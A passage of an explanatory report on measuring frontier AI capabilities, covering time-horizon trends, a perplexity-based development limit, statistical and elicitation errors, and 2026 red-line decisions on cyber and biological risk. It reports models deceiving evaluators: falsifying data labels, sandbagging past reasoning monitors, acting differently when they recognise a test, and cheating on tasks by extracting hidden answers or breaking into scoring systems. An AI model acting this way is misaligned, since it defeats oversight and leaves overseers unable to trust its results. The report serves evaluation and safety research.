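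Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement about what to study is the hard part of AI research, horizons on tasks that a program can check could grow for years without bringing a model much closer to automating the whole job.

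### Running out of tasks

METR added its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, along with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When a model can do nearly everything in a suite, the few tasks it might still fail determine the estimate. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours each and none longer, and the slope is again 0.69. A model that solves eight of them has odds of 4 to 1, which implies a horizon of 64 hours. If it solves nine, the odds are 9 to 1 and the horizon is 144 hours. Solving one more task therefore more than doubles the estimated horizon, an increase that would otherwise take more than four months of progress. A model that solves all ten could have any horizon above 144 hours.

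A result that only sets a minimum is still useful for forecasting. If the best model's horizon is at least 16 hours, the crossing should take at most 300 days on the fastest trend. The 300 days run from when METR measured the model, so counting from the May result, about 200 of them had passed by the end of November.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because somebody has to time people doing them. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 167-hour task would take 668 hours of skilled work, and doing the same for twenty such tasks would take 80 working months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guessed in early 2026 that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that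 colleagues could make tasks to measure them.

The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But as tasks get longer, the horizon depends more on estimated human times and less on measured ones. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who extends a suite this way also publish a plot of human time against difficulty for AI, so readers can see whether the two still rise together.

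In the meantime, evaluators have used smaller or less direct tests. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 tested capabilities on five chosen tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a horizon that depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 35 hours, a model would reach 167 hours in about 200 days on the fastest trend, or about 275 days if the horizon doubled every four months. The inference assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon stays the same above 16 hours, where METR could not check it with its old suite.

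### A limit based on prediction

Longer tasks would not solve the more basic problem that nobody can write a test for an ability nobody expects. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a task-free measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

Before developers teach a model to hold a conversation or reason through a problem, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly the resulting model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

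*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *p*ₙ belongs to the last token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or 1.07. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

OpenAI measures this on its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. The table's last column converts each value *L* into e^(−*L*), the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

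| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown new abilities | About 50% |

Small changes in the score have coincided with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

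The mathematics results are also why Pachocki considers the matter urgent. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. Pretraining research might make a similar leap as soon as 2027, and AI would then be finding better ways to train AI. Pachocki thinks alignment and monitoring work would probably be too slow to make the full acceleration safe.

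Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they have made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Standard reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal on X. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the call. According to A News, they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity as one of several measurements. But PYMNTS points out that Pachocki's essay set no first limit or date.

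Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity directly reflects gains from more efficient training. When a better training method improves a model without using more computing power, the model's log-perplexity usually falls. Google DeepMind's old sixfold buffer had to adjust for such gains by estimating effective compute. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure for developers to track and build limits around. Zvi, who collected many of the first reactions, wants every leading company to publish its scores.

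### What the score misses

Most of the objections concern changes made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Zvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet METR's horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

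The same history makes perplexity hard to extrapolate. Anyone extrapolating from OpenAI's scores at the end of 2025 would have expected very little change, but the scores fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured perplexity. Zvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

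Equal drops in the score don't always mean equal progress, either. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach 0, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that is 0.01 too low could matter far more at 0.68 than at 0.90.

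Comparing models from different companies is harder still, since companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Two models might predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with log-probabilities that add up to −200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer tokens, the first has an average loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this a central objection. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that its graph does not correct for the change.

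Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests a fairly simple solution to this problem, which is to divide by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Both models in the example would then score 0.29 bits per byte. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Companies can therefore compare their models if they share a test.

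But Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to that test as a special case. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the code is private, and if OpenAI published it, later models could be trained on it and get inflated scores. The choice of text also affects the results. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general ability would suggest because of what they were trained on. A company that trains mostly on medical writing might look weak on OpenAI's code for the same reason.

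Developers normally want their models to score well, but if a limit were binding, a developer close to it could gain time if its model scored badly. The developer could easily arrange this by making all of the model's predictions less confident, which raises log-perplexity without removing any of the model's knowledge. An inspector would therefore need access to the model as well as a secret, recent set of texts that no developer had chosen.

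Even an honest, comparable score would reveal little about a particular danger. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. O'Shei argues that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with access to other software, and would prefer limits based on how well models complete tasks and whether they stay within their permissions. Zvi accepts that scores and abilities have improved together, but asks how much of that is only because everything about AI improves over time.

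Tests of specific tasks are better for the dangers people have already thought of, but Pachocki wants a warning for the others. Developers could use both. Suppose they agree to stop at 0.70. A model that reaches this score might be able to find software vulnerabilities that no earlier model could, or to deceive its overseers, or it might only write better code. The score would give developers a reason to stop and run every dangerous-capability test they have, but it wouldn't show which safeguards the model needs. Vetting customers, for example, would help against misuse by criminals but not against a model that hides its intentions. That is a good reason for the proposal to tie the first limit to monitoring, which developers would need whichever ability appeared.

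## Why a test can misstate a model's capability

Forecasts and estimates of harm both start from a test score, which may be wrong. Safety margins allow for error, but evaluators can choose a sensible margin only if they know how large the errors are and whether they overstate or understate the model's capability.

### How much a few runs can show

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 3 of 10 runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but luck matters a lot in ten runs. To find the rates that fit the result, let *n* be the number of runs, *k* the number of successes seen, and *X* the number that a model with a given true rate would get. The ends of the 95% interval are the rates that satisfy

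P(*X* ≥ *k* | *p*_low) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≤ *k* | *p*_high) = 0.025

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

If a model never succeeds, evaluators can only estimate an upper limit on its success rate, as with the 300 runs in which a model never copied itself. The limit is the *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of runs. For 50 runs, it is 5.8%, so a model that fails all 50 may still be able to do the task, but it probably succeeds less than about 6% of the time under those conditions.

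A 6% success rate per attempt is high if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts stays below 10% only if the rate per attempt is about 0.1% or lower, and evaluators would need roughly 2,800 runs without a success to establish that.

Few evaluators can run a long task that many times. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran each task five times in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. A model that fails all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 45%. The researchers count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of the five runs, which excludes lucky one-off successes. This rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but it is too strict for a red line that a lucky attacker could cross, because a model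 that solves a task 20% of the time would pass only about a quarter of the time.

Larger samples can reveal behaviour that small ones miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, includes tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

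Running a model repeatedly on the same few tasks provides less information than the number of runs suggests. If the model always solves some tasks and always fails others, ten runs on each of five tasks provide only five useful observations, not 50. Evaluators who want to generalise beyond their test need more tasks as well as more runs.

### What evaluators fail to bring out

Small samples can make a score too high or too low, but poor elicitation nearly always makes it too low. One cause of poor elicitation is too small a token budget, which is the limit on how much text a model may read and write before evaluators stop it.

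AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token budget affects models' performance on cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. If a red line were set at eight-hour tasks, the same models would seem to be two doublings short of it with the smaller budget and well past it with the larger one.

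A limit on tokens understates a model's capability most on the longest tasks, because they take the most tokens. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One simulated network attack, which AISI calls The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

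Small token budgets also distort forecasts because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the large one.

Extra tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with larger ones:

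| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
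| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the typical budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

To check whether a token budget is large enough, evaluators can plot the score against the number of tokens and see whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

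Repeated attempts also raise scores, but they can make a test overstate a model's capability. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly added 9 points when they got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. A task counted as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. When only the first or last submission counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct submission makes sense for hacking, where the attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, but it overstates how much a model would help someone who cannot tell which of its answers is correct.

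A model's score also depends on its tools and safeguards. To measure what a model can do in a real attack, AISI leaves internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switches off the developer's cyber filters. But the model may still refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, and a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer in the score.

OpenAI accounts for refusals by calculating two scores. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong, below OpenAI's warning mark of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra refused 16 questions. If it had answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%. The refused questions may have been harder, but Astra would have needed only 10 of the 16 right to reach 80%.

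None of these measurements shows what an attacker could gain by retraining a model. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound, and its list of what could reveal more capability includes fine-tuning, better prompting and longer runs. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's files can retrain it, though an attacker who can reach it only through the developer's servers may be unable to.

### Models that recognise a test

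A model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, so evaluators cannot fix every low score with a bigger budget. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points to growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs.

OpenAI told its models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to test how much this could distort a score. Their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If an alert had been set at 80%, the instruction would have moved the models from above the threshold to below it. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

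This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, it weakens any argument based on a low score, and repeating the test would not help. Evaluators can instead compare the score with results on ordinary tasks that need the same skills. A model that finds bugs expertly for customers but misses similar ones in a dangerous-capability test needs closer examination.

To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. Developers now measure how often this happens, though in different ways:

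| Model | Setting | Share of runs with awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 32% |
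| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 43% |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI and Apollo count runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Anthropic examines the model's internal states and counts transcripts in which awareness appears to have shaped a real choice. Only rows from the same setting are therefore comparable, but in each setting the newer model was more aware of being tested.

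Awareness of being tested mainly affects tests of propensity. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs and shows awareness in half of all runs. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour, the rate in the other half would be 4%, which would be the better forecast for real use. On the same assumption, the corrected rate is *r* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *r* is the observed rate and *a* is the share of aware runs. At Apollo's highest figure for Astra, this correction would roughly double the observed rate. Apollo more cautiously concluded that, given the awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

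The correction assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, which isn't always true. An OpenAI study tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real sessions.

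The models' behavior seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly. When they thought it tested whether they could resist planted malicious instructions, they respected the warning 23% of the time, presumably because they took it for one of those instructions. The study matched tests to real sessions only approximately, but it still shows that evaluators cannot assume the direction of the error.

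A better check is to change how strongly a model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

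Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness that it was being tested. According to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic points out that suspicion may also help the model recognise misuse in real life, in which case suppressing it makes the test less realistic. Anthropic reported only modest effects of awareness on behaviour for the later Opus 4.8. Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 report gives little or no estimate of this effect, so readers know that awareness has risen but not how far to adjust the results.

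OpenAI used a simpler check for test awareness in its simulated coding work, where Astra set off 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra set off about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but the check would miss any awareness that a model didn't write down.

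### Cheating, memory and broken tasks

Even if a model does its best, evaluators still have to decide what counts as a success. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. On METR's software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

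| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by as much as a year and a half of progress.

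Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which is often false. When Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on a web-research benchmark, it blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved 8 of the 11, and its overall score dropped only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

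The best remedy is therefore to remove the shortcut and run the task again, when evaluators have the resources. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Other models also try to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cyber tasks attempted to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly do so more often. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, which slows its work. For a cyber red line, the cheating may itself be evidence of capability, because a model that breaks into the scoring software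 has shown some hacking skill.

Memorisation can also inflate a score. Gekker and colleagues note that if a model's training data included a known software weakness, a test built on it may measure recall instead of the ability to find new weaknesses. Anthropic recommends new and varied test questions for this reason in a paper of 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard. Developers use AI judges to mark answers that a simple program cannot check, and the paper warns that these judges may favour longer answers or rate a response containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

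Some of these biases are easy to correct once evaluators have measured them. On one of OpenAI's medical benchmarks, longer answers tend to score higher, so the company subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment reduces GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

Faulty tasks usually lower a model's score. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that nobody could solve it, and a score that included the task would have counted this as the model's failure. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems, so the task still provided some information about its behaviour.

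A task can also work as intended but leave the ability it was built to test untested, because the model fails at an earlier step. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment. But AISI explains that the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about whether it could attack the industrial part.

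Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 tasks in a set of 100 reject every correct solution. Those tasks account for a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half the failures of a model that scores 90%. No model can score above 95%, so an alert set at 96% could never go off. Evaluators can look for faulty tasks by having people check the ones that no model solves, although those may just be the hardest.

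### From "no evidence" to "cannot rule it out"

Developers used to justify releases mainly by what their models could not do. As Lawrence Chan of METR explains in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, companies implicitly treated low benchmark scores as evidence of safety, since a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a weapon. Errors of the size described here made little difference to that argument while models were far below the thresholds.

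Near a threshold, the same errors can decide whether a model needs special safeguards, so the standard of proof matters. Under the older standard, a developer may release a model without special safeguards unless tests provide evidence of the dangerous capability. The newer standard requires safeguards unless tests can rule the capability out. For example, Astra's raw score of 63% on the laboratory test is below the 80% mark, so on its own it provides no evidence of danger. But the true figure could be as high as 90%, so the test cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI uses the higher figure, not the raw score, for its biological assessments, and it strengthened Astra's cyber safeguards after concluding only that the model might be at the Critical level.

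The newer standard fits the direction of the errors better. Small budgets, refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks all make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating and memorised answers make it look stronger, but evaluators can often find these by reading transcripts, whereas a transcript doesn't show what the model would have done with ten times the budget.

Evaluators can never rule a capability out. A model that has failed every run might succeed on the next one, somebody may invent a better prompt next year, and the model may be sandbagging in a way that evaluators cannot detect. A strict requirement to rule out dangerous capabilities would therefore class every model as dangerous, including weak ones, and would not help a developer decide which models need safeguards.

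The objection defeats the strict version, but developers can use a weaker one that states what they have to rule out, for whom and with how much confidence. For example, a developer could claim "with 95% confidence, an attacker with internet access and 50 million tokens per attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time." About 300 independent, representative runs without a success would support this claim, provided the model performed at its full ability. AISI is addressing part of the problem by looking for "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

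A developer can fairly easily show that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model also fails simpler tasks that the dangerous one depends on. For a strong model that may be able to deliberately underperform without being detected, the hardest part is establishing that it was trying. The developer would need separate evidence that the model lacks the skill, and for the best models such evidence may not exist.

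Once a developer cannot rule out a capability, Chan expects its argument to shift from what the model can do to whether safeguards would stop it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops tests of safeguards in which people play the part of a model trying to defeat them. Small samples limit these tests too. If 50 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. The testers may also have missed a method that a more capable model would find.

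## How evaluators judged four red lines in practice

In 2026, developers had to use imperfect tests to decide whether particular models had crossed their red lines. The most complete record is for cyberattacks, where OpenAI judged its models against two successive levels within seven months.

### Cyberattack: High as a precaution

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. To make this testable, OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage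 at scale or avoid detection.

OpenAI treated the three skills as prerequisites for High and chose a test and a passing mark for each. A model that fails any of the tests can't be High. Passing all three doesn't prove that it is, because the tests leave out active defenders and the clutter of a real network, but OpenAI applies the High safeguards anyway.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles, but it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for the older model. On CVE-Bench, which tests how reliably a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for the older model. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. OpenAI ran its 34 challenges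 three times each, so the gap was about three runs out of 102, and chance could easily have put both models on the same side of the threshold.

A model passed a simulated attack scenario if it succeeded once in 16 tries, so a model with only a 5% chance per try would pass 56% of the time. This forgiving rule is reasonable for a warning, but passing doesn't show the consistency that OpenAI calls for based on its analysis of past incidents. Irregular found that a near-final version of the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test called CyScenarioBench.

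OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and was acting as a precaution. Sam Altman was less careful on X, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same question about the Critical level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these:

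- find previously unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention
- devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

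By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known browser flaws, but the score was weaker evidence than it appeared. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

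The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, then supervised without offering ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

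Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Both sets of findings can be true. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of a task), while Irregular tested without the public internet. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI had to decide whether a browser, an operating system and some smaller finds amount to "many" critical systems, a question that can't be settled by a score. Reading "many" loosely was the cautious choice, since a strict reading would have meant waiting for more successful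 attacks.

### What the simulated networks add

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide an outside check, though AISI doesn't decide whether a model is High or Critical. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

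A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version's higher score could be luck. But it also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it had probably improved. A decision about one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if both have the same name.

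The Last Ones falls short of both of OpenAI's levels because its network is weakly defended. Nobody is watching for intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, notes that sceptics gave another reason for doubt: GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence about harm more than about capability, since GPT-5.5's safeguards or attackers' slowness to adopt it could also explain it.

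On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder simulation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The target was a fictional research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 11 runs, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 72%, which is still high for an attack that cost a median of $429.

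This comes close to OpenAI's condition about new attacks on hardened targets. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) recounts. The same article lists what made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond.
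- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services from the start.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI's result supports OpenAI's September decision if "hardened" refers to software and settings. If it includes people who watch for attacks and respond, neither OpenAI nor AISI has tested AI against a hardened target.

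### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has a line for known weapons, CB-1, and one for new weapons, CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a new weapon requires.

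Anthropic treated Mythos 5 and then Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September 2026, it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can help experts a great deal without replacing them, so that admission does not necessarily put Mythos 5 over the line. If ten specialists finish a project in half the time, the uplift is large, but a team without those specialists may still be unable to start. However, Anthropic's assessment also considers acceleration. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, describes the question as whether models can substitute for expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. If acceleration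 counts, it is hard to tell significant uplift from a crossing of the line. MCNAIR also notes that Anthropic's decision depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May.

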